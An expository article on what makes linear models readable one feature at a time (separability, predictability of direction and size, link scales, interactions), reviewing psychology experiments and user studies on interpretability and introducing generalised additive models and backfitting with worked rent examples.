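# Why linear models can be read feature by feature, and how much of that neural networks can keep

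## What makes a linear model readable one feature at a time

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand a model, but the word has no agreed technical meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers use it for several different ideas, often without defining it, and argued that any claim about interpretability should define it first. One fairly concrete definition is that a person can take a model's inputs one at a time and work out what each does to the output. Linear models can be read this way. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for training its credit models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model. Neural networks generally can't be read one input at a time, because their layers of nonlinear arithmetic mix the inputs together. Many designs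 fall between the two, and judging them requires an exact account of what makes a linear model readable.

A model, for this purpose, is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. Each number in the list is a feature. Here is a model of monthly rent with two features and invented figures:

rent in euros = 200 + 12 × (floor area in square metres) − 5 × (minutes to the city centre)

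The numbers 12 and −5 are the weights. Normally a fitting procedure picks them, along with the constant 200, so that the predictions come close to recorded rents. For a flat of 50 square metres, 20 minutes from the centre, the model predicts 200 + 600 − 100 = 700 euros. The effect of a feature is the change in the output when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Going from 50 to 60 square metres adds 120 euros whether the flat is 20 or 90 minutes from the centre, and anyone who knows the weight can work this out in their head.

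### Separability and predictability

In *It's FLAN time! Summing feature-wise latent representations for interpretability*, Nguyen, Vasilaki and Rodríguez Martínez (2021) attribute the readability of linear models to two characteristics, which they used to motivate their own neural network. The first, separability of features, means that a user can examine each feature's effect apart from the others, because a linear model ignores interactions unless someone adds an interaction term as an extra feature. The second, predictability of the output, means that a person can easily understand a straight-line relationship between one feature and the output, and can still do so with several features if their effects are separable.

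Separability has an exact definition. Write f(a, z) for the output when the feature in question has the value a and all the other features have the values z. The feature is separable if

f(b, z) − f(a, z) = f(b, z′) − f(a, z′)

for all values a and b of the feature and all settings z and z′ of the others. In the rent model both sides equal 12 × (b − a) for area, and z has dropped out.

Predictability depends on the person predicting as well as on the function. Suppose someone learns that a feature changes from a to b but learns nothing about the other features, z. To say which way the output moves, they need f(b, z) − f(a, z) to have the same sign for every z. They also need a rule short enough to use, such as "more area, more rent", and whether people can use a given rule has to be tested by experiment. The simplest functions that meet the sign condition are monotone in the feature, meaning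 that raising it never lowers the output (or never raises it), whatever the other features are.

Predicting the size of an effect as well as its direction is a much stronger requirement. Nobody can predict an amount that depends on z without knowing z, so someone who knows only the change in one feature can predict the size of the effect only if that feature is separable. This is why Nguyen and colleagues make predictability with several features conditional on separability. In models with interactions, only the direction might still be predictable from the change in one feature.

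### Full separability means an additive model

If every feature of a function is separable, the function must be a constant plus one function per feature. The proof is short. Pick any reference input c = (c₁, …, cₙ), and let gᵢ(xᵢ) be the change in the output when feature i alone moves from cᵢ to xᵢ while the others stay at their reference values. Now go from c to an arbitrary input x by changing one feature at a time. At step i, feature i moves from cᵢ to xᵢ while the others stand at some mixture of old and new values. By separability the mixture makes no difference, so the step changes the output by exactly gᵢ(xᵢ). Adding up the steps gives

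f(x) = f(c) + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

The converse follows directly, since changing feature i in such a sum changes only gᵢ. The argument doesn't require f to be smooth or the gᵢ to be straight lines. It does require every combination of feature values to be a possible input, because the path from c to x passes through combinations that may never occur in the data. This condition matters again below, for features built from other features.

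A function of this form is an additive model. In *Function Trees*, Friedman (2024) defines two features as interacting if the effect of changing one on the function depends on the value of the other. He states that a feature that interacts with no others enters the function as a separate term, which an analyst can study in isolation.

A function f of two features that each take the values 0 and 1 is additive, meaning a sum of one-feature functions, exactly when the mixed difference f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is zero. An appendix to *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) proves this. For example, an alarm that sounds (output 1) only when two sensors both fire has a mixed difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so no additive model can reproduce it. With more than two values per feature, the same check applies to every pair of values, and with more than two features, it applies to each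 pair of features at every setting of the others.

A model whose output contains an interaction therefore cannot be separable in every feature, however it is plotted or summarised. Suppose the rent model had a further term, −0.1 × area × minutes. An extra square metre would then add 10 euros at 20 minutes from the centre (12 − 2) and 6 euros at 60 minutes (12 − 6). Moving from 50 to 60 square metres would add 100 euros at the nearer address and 60 at the farther one, and the 40-euro difference could not be assigned to either feature alone. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) notes that with interactions, a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, and no single plot shows how a feature affects the prediction. Averaging over the other features does produce a single plot, but Friedman warns that such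 an average mixes the properties of the function with those of the data used for averaging.

A model with interactions may still have weaker properties that help in reading it. Some features may stay separable while others interact. Friedman uses an eight-feature test function in which one feature enters alone, the features in each of two pairs interact with each other, and the other three interact as a group. The lone feature is fully separable, and each group is separable from the rest as a block. A model may also be separable within a region of the inputs, or after a change of output scale. Even without separability, the direction of a feature's effect may stay constant.

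### Four cases

Separability and predictability of direction are independent of each other, as four small functions of two features show.

| Function | What raising x₁ does | Separable | Direction predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 2x₁ + 3x₂ | Each unit adds 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of irregular curves: sin(7x₁) + sin(5x₂) | From 1 to 2 adds 0.33 and from 2 to 3 subtracts 0.15, at every x₂ | Yes | Only with the curve at hand |
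| Rising, with an interaction: x₁ × x₂, both positive | From 1 to 2 adds 1 when x₂ = 1 and 10 when x₂ = 10 | No | Yes, always up |
| Unrestricted: sin(x₁ × x₂) | From 1 to 2 adds 0.07 when x₂ = 1 and subtracts 1.67 when x₂ = 2 | No | No |

People who build additive models tend to underrate how hard a sum of irregular curves is to read. Each feature's effect is perfectly separate, and a user who has the plot can look up the effect of any change. But the user has to look it up every time, because no short rule describes the curve. *BAM* (2026) criticizes additive models that replace each weight with a free-form curve, because the curves can be hard to interpret on their own. It restricts the curves to a compact formula instead.

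The product x₁ × x₂ is the opposite case. A user can be certain that increasing one feature raises the output, but can't tell by how much without knowing the other feature. Knowing the direction is enough for some purposes. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt could ever count against them needs to know the direction of the effect for every possible applicant, but not its size.

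### Two other accounts of the same readability

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) gives four properties that explain why people find linear models interpretable. First, a linear model has a simple geometrical meaning, a flat surface over the space of inputs. Second, its parameters have an intuitive meaning, because each weight is the strength with which its feature counts. Third, it is additive. Fourth, the same change in an input leads to the same change in the output everywhere, so the local shape of the function is also its global shape. Räz points out that only linear models have this last property, because only they have constant derivatives everywhere.

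Additivity in this list is the same property as separability. The local-to-global property is stronger, because it requires that the effect of a step depend neither on the other features, which is separability, nor on where the step starts. An additive model with curves meets only the first condition. To find the effect of moving a feature from a to b, its user must know both values, while the user of a linear model needs only b − a. Someone who knows that the rent model is linear can recover all of it from three predictions: one for any flat, one for the same flat with an extra square metre, and one for the same flat a minute farther out. For an additive model, they would have to trace each curve along its whole length, though they could do so at a single setting of the other features. A decision tree splits the inputs into regions and gives a constant prediction in each, so its behaviour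 in one region can't be used to infer its behaviour in the next.

Separability is one way to make a model understandable, but not the only one. Räz counts small decision trees as highly interpretable, even though their splits can involve interactions among many features, because a person can follow a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. Predictability is close to an idea from the philosophy of science that Räz takes from de Regt and Dieks, that a person grasps a representation to the extent that they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating. In a linear model of rent, one such consequence is that rent rises with area.

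*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons why linear models are readable in this way, and starts from them to develop networks whose weights vary with the input. The features are anchored in observations, such as measurements. Each weight gives the positive or negative contribution of its feature to the prediction. The model adds these contributions without conflating them. Räz's list does not require anchored features, and neither do separability and predictability as defined above, which take the features as given. If the two inputs to the rent model were unlabelled mixtures of area and distance, the model would still be separable and predictable, but a tenant could not learn from its weights how area or distance affects the rent.

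A contribution, in the sense of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, also differs slightly from an effect. The contribution of area to the 700-euro prediction is 12 × 50 = 600 euros. If area is instead measured as the difference from a typical 60 square metres, and the constant is adjusted to match, the contribution becomes −120 euros, although the model's predictions stay the same. The effect of going from 50 to 60 square metres is 120 euros either way. Because contributions depend on where zero lies, a list of them means little without a stated baseline.

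### Lipton's objections and Räz's reply

Lipton doubts that linear models deserve their reputation for interpretability, partly because they can be very large. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time, a property he calls simulatability. A linear model with a very large number of features fails this test, and a compact neural network might do better. Räz accepts the point but denies that it is specific to linear models, because interpretability comes in degrees and falls for every kind of model as the number of inputs grows. In a linear model, an analyst can limit the loss by fitting a sparse model, in which most weights are zero. Even with ten thousand features, the weight on each one still gives its effect exactly, although a person can no longer grasp the model as a whole.

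Lipton argues that linear models often need inputs that experts have heavily processed by hand to match the accuracy of neural networks, and that the individual inputs then lose their intuitive meaning. A model can therefore remain linear but lose what he calls decomposability, the property that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

He also finds the weights fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. People at high risk are presumably more likely to get the vaccine, so without those indicators the weight on vaccination also reflects their higher risk.

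Räz answers both complaints by distinguishing between understanding a model and understanding the world with a model. He grants that dependence on the choice of variables is a real problem, but argues that this problem and that of engineered features both concern how the model relates to the world. The function a model computes is separate from that relation, and a person can understand the function completely even if it misdescribes the flu.

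For fragility the reply seems right. A positive weight on vaccination in a fitted model correctly describes how the model will treat a vaccinated patient. But that can be of little help to a scientist. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear models to data on 21,263 superconducting materials, using 81 features to predict the temperature below which a material loses its electrical resistance. With 200 data points per feature, the model fit well, explaining 73.8% of the variance in the training data and 73.5% in new data. Yet the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass received weights of opposite sign, even though the two features carry nearly the same information and correlate with that temperature in the same direction.

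The cause is correlation among the features. The variance of a weight grows in proportion to 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the other features predict this one. Sharma and colleagues found that this factor was around 10,000 for one feature, a weighted mean of the atomic radius, so the standard deviation of its weight was about 100 times what it would be without the correlation. That feature had one of the largest weights in the model. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, removed most of the sign flips, but the pattern of weights then shifted with the strength of the penalty while the accuracy hardly changed. Each of these models is perfectly separable and predictable, but they give different readings of the same data, and someone who has only one of them can't tell.

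Räz's reply is less convincing for engineered features, because there the difficulty affects the function itself. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that a model is linear relative to a fixed set of input features, and that a different set changes what counts as linear. If area × minutes is treated as a third feature, the rent model with its extra term becomes linear in three features, with a fixed weight for each. But nobody can enlarge a flat while keeping both its distance in minutes and that product fixed, unless the distance is zero. The proof of additivity therefore uses combinations of feature values that cannot occur, and the weight on area describes a change that cannot happen. The effect of a flat's area on its rent still depends on its distance. Anyone judging a claim of separability has to check whether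 a user can change the features one at a time.

### The scale of the output

Separability also depends on the units of the output. The standard example is logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of an event such as a loan default. The model computes a weighted sum s exactly as a linear model does, treats s as the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts it to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Every feature is separable on the log-odds scale, but none is separable on the probability scale if at least two features have nonzero weights. This is because the effect of changing one feature on the probability depends on the starting value of s, which depends on the other features. Adding 1 to s raises the probability by 15 percentage points when s starts at −2 (from 0.12 to 0.27), but by only 7 points when s starts at 2 (from 0.88 to 0.95).

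*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) shows how a logistic model's weights can mislead the people it affects. Alice has a predicted risk of 0.1 and Bob one of 0.25, and the model labels anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Both learn that the weight on some feature is 1.61, so one more unit multiplies the odds by five. The extra unit would raise Alice's risk to about 0.357, which leaves her label unchanged, and Bob's to 0.625, which makes him high-risk. Although the information is accurate, neither could easily have foreseen how the extra unit would affect their own result.

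Converting log-odds to probability preserves the direction of each feature's effect. The probability always rises with the log-odds, so increasing a feature with a positive weight raises the probability for Alice, Bob and everyone else. On the probability scale, logistic regression is therefore a rising function with interactions.

A modeller can restore separability by changing the link, the fixed function that relates the sum to the probability. Dervovic and colleagues replace the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. The weight of 1.61 then becomes 0.31, which is added to the probability for both Alice and Bob, and they end at 0.41 and 0.56. The predictions rank cases slightly less accurately and lose somewhat more in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Effects are still not constant near the ends, where the line stops. *A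 tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* defends the log-odds scale because a constant effect on log-odds is valid over the whole range of probabilities. The resulting change in probability shrinks towards zero where the outcome is nearly certain and a treatment has little room to change it. But a treatment effect that is constant in log-odds differs from patient to patient in absolute risk, even when nothing about the patients alters how the treatment works, as *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains.

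A change of scale can also remove an interaction. The product x₁ × x₂ has an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, is additive. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) discusses this puzzle. Statisticians call such an interaction removable. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a lung cancer study that compared people with neither exposure to three other groups. The risk was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times as high for people exposed to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for people with both exposures. If the excess risks added, the joint figure would be 30.9. If the risks multiplied, which is additivity on the log scale, it would be 221.3. The data fell significantly below the multiplicative prediction and did not differ significantly from the additive one. So smoking and asbestos interact on the log scale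 but may not interact on the risk scale. Absolute risk was the relevant scale for deciding whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking, and on that scale smoking added about as much risk for them as for anyone else.

Changing the outcome's scale to remove an interaction is not always wise. Berrington de González and Cox give the example of a cube root that makes effects additive but that nobody can interpret unless the outcome is a volume. A model on that scale is separable but loses some of the predictability that separability was meant to provide.

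Some interactions remain on every scale. Suppose an output is 1 if either of two conditions holds and 0 otherwise. Making a condition true never lowers the output, so the direction of its effect is predictable, but it raises the output only when the other condition is false, and relabelling 0 and 1 doesn't change that. An interaction is more serious when the effect reverses direction. In a large British cohort that Berrington de González and Cox describe, women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of women who had never used it. Among obese women, the figure was 0.67. Increasing transformations of risk preserve the direction of every change, so none can make the therapy's effect the same for both groups.

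## Testing with people whether a relationship can be read

Mathematics alone can't show that people find separable, straight-line effects easy to read. Nguyen and colleagues support the claim about separability with a psychology article on how people learn complex functions, and the claim about predictability with a doctoral thesis in psychology on function learning. This research deals with functions of a single input, so it is better evidence about straight lines than about separability, which matters only when a model has two or more features. Other psychologists have tested people on functions of several inputs, and computer scientists have given people fitted models to work with.

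### Learning a function of one input

In a function-learning experiment, a participant sees the value of one quantity, such as the length of a bar, predicts the value of another, and then sees the correct answer. After many trials, the experimenter stops giving answers and tests the participant on new values. Byun found in two experiments, reported in the 1995 thesis *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, that linear functions were easier to learn than power functions and other curves that only rise or only fall.

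Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues reviewed this research in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs* and ranked functions by how hard they are to learn. Rising straight lines were the easiest, followed by rising curves, falling functions, functions that both rise and fall, and repeating waves, although only one experiment had tested waves. Participants also seemed to expect a rising line from the start. When the true function was S-shaped, their early answers correlated most strongly with a straight line, and the match to the curve improved only with practice.

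This ranking supports treating a constant direction as part of predictability, since people learn functions that only rise or only fall faster than functions that change direction. It also counts against additive models with irregular curves, such as a sum of sine waves, because their parts have the shape people find hardest to learn.

Straight lines do not always have an advantage. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that it depends on the scale. In one experiment, participants matched movements to the duration of a tone, and linear functions had the advantage only after the researchers measured both quantities logarithmically. A straight line on two logarithmic scales is a power function in the original units. Hallgren, in a thesis held at Michigan State University, found that a linear rule was no easier to learn than a nonlinear one.

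The names of the variables matter as well as the shape of the relationship. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, people do best when the names suggest the true relationship and worst when they suggest the opposite, for example when quality falls as price rises. Byun found that even participants who had learned a function very well tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they had to extrapolate. A user of a fitted model has an easier job than these participants, because the user can see the weight or the curve. But the user may still answer from expectation without looking at it, and a model that agrees with common sense will then seem more readable than it is.

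Nguyen and colleagues also cite an article for separability, but its support is weaker. *Compositional inductive biases in function learning* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2017) found that people prefer to continue a pattern in ways built from simple parts, and that they judge patterns built this way to be more predictable. The group had already reported several of the experiments in *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*. In one of them, 52 participants saw 20 curves and chose among three ways to continue each. They chose the continuation produced by a model that combines lines, waves and smooth variation 69% of the time. Another 65 participants chose this kind of continuation 68% of the time, even though the curves came from a rival model without such parts.

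However, the parts in these experiments could be multiplied as well as added. For example, a wave that grows steadily along a line is a product of two parts and counts as compositional. Each curve also had only one input, so participants never had to tell the effects of two features apart. Their preference for patterns with simple parts is compatible with the idea that separability helps, but doesn't show that it does.

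### Judging from several features

Psychologists who study judgement from several features, which they call cues, have compared additive and interacting combinations directly. Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2004), in *Representational Shifts in a Multiple-Cue Judgment Task with Continuous Cues*, had 32 students judge how many milligrams of a substance a plant contained. Each plant had four properties, such as the number of weeks in bloom, with values from 0 to 10. Write s for the weighted sum 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄. Apart from random noise, the amount was

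additive task: 500 + s

multiplicative task: 509.05 + 0.545 × e^(s/18).

The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per feature. In the additive task, raising x₁ from 0 to 10 always adds 40 milligrams. In the multiplicative task, it adds about 4.5 milligrams when the other properties are all 0 and about 126 when they are all 10. Each effect has the same direction in both tasks, so the comparison isolates the loss of separability fairly well, although the multiplicative task also replaces straight lines with curves.

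The students practised on 300 plants with feedback and then judged 44 without it. The typical error (root mean square) was 14.45 milligrams in the additive task and 23.56 in the multiplicative one. Part of this gap is probably because the multiplicative test covered a wider range of amounts, up to 650 milligrams instead of 600. Practice stopped at 590 in both tasks. The students' answers for plants more extreme than any they had practised on are more informative. In the additive task these answers were suitably extreme, at least when all four properties raised the amount, but in the multiplicative task they stayed within the range the students had seen.

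Karlsson and colleagues' explanation is that people can form a rule for each feature and add up the results, but judge by remembering similar examples when the features multiply. When all effects were positive, a model of adding up features accounted for only 21% of the variation in judgements in the multiplicative task, while a model of recalling examples accounted for 74%. In the additive task the two models did about equally well, at 77% and 75%, so the evidence that people used rules there is less clear. The typical error in the additive task rose from 11.69 to 17.21 when two of the four properties lowered the amount, even though the task was just as separable.

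Olsson, Enqvist and Juslin (2005), in *Non-linear Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, tested a more extreme interaction, in which a feature's effect can also reverse direction. In their first experiment, 30 students judged the toxicity of imaginary bugs from four features, each present or absent. With the same weights as before, toxicity was 50 + s in one task and 60 − 0.4 × (s − 5)² in the second, again with some noise. In the second task, the strongest feature adds 9.6 points when the other three are absent and subtracts 9.6 when they are all present.

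Values in both tasks ranged from 50 to 60, which makes the errors easier to compare than those of Karlsson and colleagues. The typical error was 1.54 in the linear task and 3.02 in the curved one. A student who ignored the bugs and always answered 57, the average toxicity in the curved task, would have had an error of about 3.3. After 220 practice trials, students in the curved task did only slightly better than that.

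The harder task in each experiment is a single curve applied to a weighted sum, like logistic regression on the probability scale. Showing people the sum itself seems to help. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) found that people approximate non-additive combinations with various additive shortcuts. These are surprisingly accurate, but people consistently reach the correct combination only when the problem is framed additively.

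People habitually add the effects of features, so they may read a model with interactions as if it were additive and feel no difficulty. In two experiments reported in *Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks*, Collsiöö, Juslin and colleagues found that people rely more on adding when the features appear as numbers than when they appear as words.

Slovic and Brehmer, in *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments*, found no support for the idea that people who have to combine several curves treat each as a straight line to save effort. Their three experiments varied the subject matter, the number of features and the shapes of the relationships. The result is mildly encouraging for additive models with curves, because it suggests that having to combine features doesn't in itself make people ignore the curves' shapes.

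### Predicting what a fitted model will do

User studies replace the hidden rule of these experiments with a trained model that people can inspect. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Everyone worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The models had between two and five features with neutral names such as a and b. Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for a given input, using a worksheet for the regression and the network. They then answered a what-if question, giving the output for the same input with one feature changed. They could see their earlier work but had no blanks for redoing the calculation.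 Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time on each question.

| Model | Output correct | What-if answer correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

As a defender of separability would expect, logistic regression beat the network on the what-if question, where the network's score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But decision trees, despite their interactions, clearly beat logistic regression on both questions.

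Part of the explanation is that readers of a tree only have to compare numbers and follow branches, while the worksheet for logistic regression required them to multiply by decimals, add up, and raise 2.7 to a power. Separability does allow a shortcut for the what-if question. Participants could multiply the change in the feature by its weight, add the result to the old total, and check whether the new total was still on the same side of the threshold. Few seem to have managed this, since a score of 62% is what would result if a quarter of them worked out the answer and the rest guessed. People may need to be told about the shortcut.

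The yes-or-no format also makes the study an indirect test of predictability. A participant may know which way a feature pushes the output but not whether the push is large enough to change the answer.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked participants for numbers instead. They ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, using linear models that predict New York apartment prices. The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The researchers chose ordinary test apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded predictions, so that only the presentation differed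 between groups.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. In a pilot for a later experiment, people in this condition gave price estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction, probably because they had learned the two weights from earlier apartments. With eight features, people who saw the weights guessed the model's predictions worse than any other group, including people who saw no weights. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

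The eight-feature model is perfectly separable, so separability doesn't guarantee that people can predict a model's output. To predict it, they must add up eight products, and the weight on the total number of rooms is negative, which is puzzling. The experiments did not test whether people could tell the effect of a single feature, such as one more bathroom, which is still given by a single weight.

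*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) used a task that comes closer to such questions. Participants changed features step by step until a model's predicted price fell within a target range. They needed 8.00 steps on average with a model trained to be easier to explain and 11.45 with a normally trained one. The task was also easier for an algorithm when it used the specially trained model, so some of the gain may have come from predictions that were easier to adjust rather than from better understanding.

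### Noticing mistakes and trusting the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it is wrong. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it counted every bathroom at full value. All groups with a model overestimated the price compared with people who had none. In both the first and the second experiment, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its bad prediction than those who did not.

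In the third experiment, 999 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the researchers found no difference between those who could see its weights and those who couldn't. In the fourth, the researchers warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less when they could see the weights, but with it the researchers found no significant difference. They suggest that the numbers on the screen distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment. People may also have stuck to their own earlier guess of the model's output, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment did not ask for one.

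The researchers themselves saw from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms when everything else was held fixed, and they designed the odd apartment to exploit this mistake. So visible weights can help someone who has time to study a model but still hinder someone who has to judge one case after another.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affects people's ability to tell which of two models is more accurate. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. Fewer features made a model easier to predict in the apartment experiments, but judging which model is better is a different skill, and fewer features may not help with it.

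Trust also has to be measured separately, and behaviour is a better guide to it than opinion. In the first experiment of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model with hidden ones, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their own price estimates followed both models equally closely. The third experiment used a standard measure called weight of advice, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction m, and u₂ is the estimate afterwards. The measure is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. It did not differ significantly between those two presentations either. Greater trust would have helped on ordinary apartments, where people would have done better, on average, to follow the model.

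Ratings of how easy a model is to understand are opinions. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) collected such ratings for linear models and for an additive model with six visible contributions and a remainder computed by a black box. The ratings differed little. People rated the additive model as easier to understand than a linear model with 14 features when the remainder made up 10% of the prediction, even though all of the linear model's contributions were visible. The additive model's rating fell when the remainder grew to 40%. Such ratings may help to forecast whether people will accept a model, but they can't show whether anyone can predict its output.

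### A procedure for a new model

The user studies by Slack et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. used models whose effects are straight lines on some scale, as well as trees and small networks. Their results may not apply to a model with curves or limited interactions, so someone who builds one needs to run their own test.

Before involving participants, the tester computes how much the model's output changes when one feature goes from a to b, f(b, z) − f(a, z), at many realistic settings z of the other features. If this difference varies by no more than users would tolerate, the feature is separable in practice. The tester also checks whether the difference ever changes sign. Experiments then show whether people can use the regularities found this way.

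The tester next assigns participants at random to groups. One group sees the model with its weights, curves or other readable parts. The control group sees the same cases and predictions with those parts hidden. A third group can use an ordinary linear model for comparison, on cases where the two models roughly agree. All groups get the same practice cases. For their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a pilot to choose a sample of about 250 people per group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the models. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which is worth copying because testers could otherwise choose among many outcomes after seeing the results.

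In the forward-prediction task, participants see a complete input and estimate the model's output as a number. The score is the distance between their estimate and the actual output. This task measures whether people can combine all the features, so it gets harder as features are added, even in a linear model.

In the one-feature what-if task, participants see a case with its prediction and learn that one feature changes. They say whether the output rises or falls, and then by how much. Four details make this task informative:

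- The correct direction should be up in half of the questions and down in the other half, so that guessing gives 50%.
- Some questions should hide the other features. If a feature is separable and people read it correctly, hiding the others should make no difference.
- The same change should appear in at least two different settings of the other features. If ten extra square metres add 100 euros near the centre and 60 farther out, as in the rent model with an interaction, someone who answers 80 both times is reading the model as additive, which is the mistake to expect from people who habitually add.
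- Some effects should run against common sense, or the features should have neutral names. Otherwise participants can score well from general knowledge without reading the model.

Tests of whether people notice the model's mistakes and how much they trust it need different participants or a separate session, because guessing the model's output may influence a person's own estimate. To test whether people notice mistakes, the tester includes cases where the model is known to be badly wrong and measures how far people's estimates are from its prediction. To test trust, the tester asks people for an estimate before and after they see the prediction, using both cases where the model is reliable and cases where it isn't. The results of these tests are not evidence for or against separability or predictability.

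| Claim about the model | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| A feature is separable | The calculated effect of the same change varies with the other features |
| People can use that separability | What-if answers get worse when the other features are hidden, or differ between settings where the true effect is the same |
| The direction of an effect is predictable | The calculated sign varies, or people name the direction no more often correctly than the control group |
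| The size of an effect is predictable | Estimates of the amount are no closer than in the control group, or are close only where the effect matches common sense |
| People can predict the whole output | Forward predictions are no closer than in the control group |

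## Replacing each weight by a curve in a generalised additive model

A weight gives every step in a feature the same effect, wherever the step starts. Many relationships don't work like this. Among adults with pneumonia, the risk of dying hardly changes between the ages of 18 and 50 but climbs steeply after 66. A generalised additive model (GAM), a type of model that the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1986, allows for this by replacing each weight with a curve:

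g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with features x₁ to xₙ, β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a shape function, the curve for one feature. The link function g relates the expected outcome to the sum. For rents, g can leave the expected outcome as it is, so the sum is the predicted rent. For a yes-or-no outcome, g usually converts the probability to log-odds. Linear and logistic regression are special cases in which every curve is a straight line.

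The formula doesn't fix the height of each curve. Someone could raise the area curve in a rent model by 100 euros everywhere, lower the distance curve by 100 euros, and get the same prediction for every flat. The data can't distinguish between these versions, so modellers follow a convention, usually shifting each curve until its average over the training data is zero and absorbing the shifts into β₀. A height of +0.3 then means 0.3 more than the average training case. Centring doesn't alter any effect, because a vertical shift cancels out of fⱼ(b) − fⱼ(a). It also lets an analyst delete a curve without changing the average score. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) value this in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* because it makes a model easier to edit. The average predicted probability can still shift slightly, since the link is not a straight line.

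### Fitting the curves one at a time

The traditional fitting procedure is backfitting, which Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman introduced in 1985. It updates one curve at a time while holding the others fixed. In an invented example, six flats have exactly additive rents. A large flat costs 300 euros more than a small one, and a distant flat costs 100 euros less than a central one.

| Number of flats | Size | Location | Rent in euros |
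|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Small | Central | 600 |
| 1 | Small | Distant | 500 |
| 1 | Large | Central | 900 |
| 2 | Large | Distant | 800 |

Simple averages are misleading here because the large flats are mostly far out. Central and distant flats both cost 700 euros on average, as if location had no effect. Backfitting corrects for this in four steps:

1. Set the constant to the average rent, 700 euros, and both curves to zero.
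2. Update the size curve. Subtract the constant and the current location curve from each rent, and average the remainders for each size. This gives −133.3 for small flats and +133.3 for large ones.
3. Update the location curve in the same way, subtracting the constant and the new size curve. This gives +44.4 for central flats and −44.4 for distant ones.
4. Centre any curve whose average has drifted from zero (neither has here), and go back to step 2 until the curves stop changing.

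The second round gives ±148.1 for size and ±49.4 for location, and the third gives ±149.8 and ±49.9. The values approach ±150 and ±50, which match the true differences of 300 and 100 euros. Each round multiplies the remaining error by the square of the correlation between the two features, here (1/3)² = 1/9, so the curves settle more slowly when features are more strongly correlated.

For a feature with many values, such as area in square metres, a smoother replaces the group averages. A common choice is a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. The procedure penalises bends so that the spline follows the trend rather than every data point. Current statistical software often fits all the splines together instead of in turn.

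No fitting procedure can separate the effects of two features that always move together. Suppose the data contained only the small central flats and the large distant ones. If backfitting started with size, the size curve would account for the whole 200-euro difference and the location curve would be constant. Starting with location would reverse this. Both models would predict every rent in the data correctly.

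### Trees, networks and shared functions

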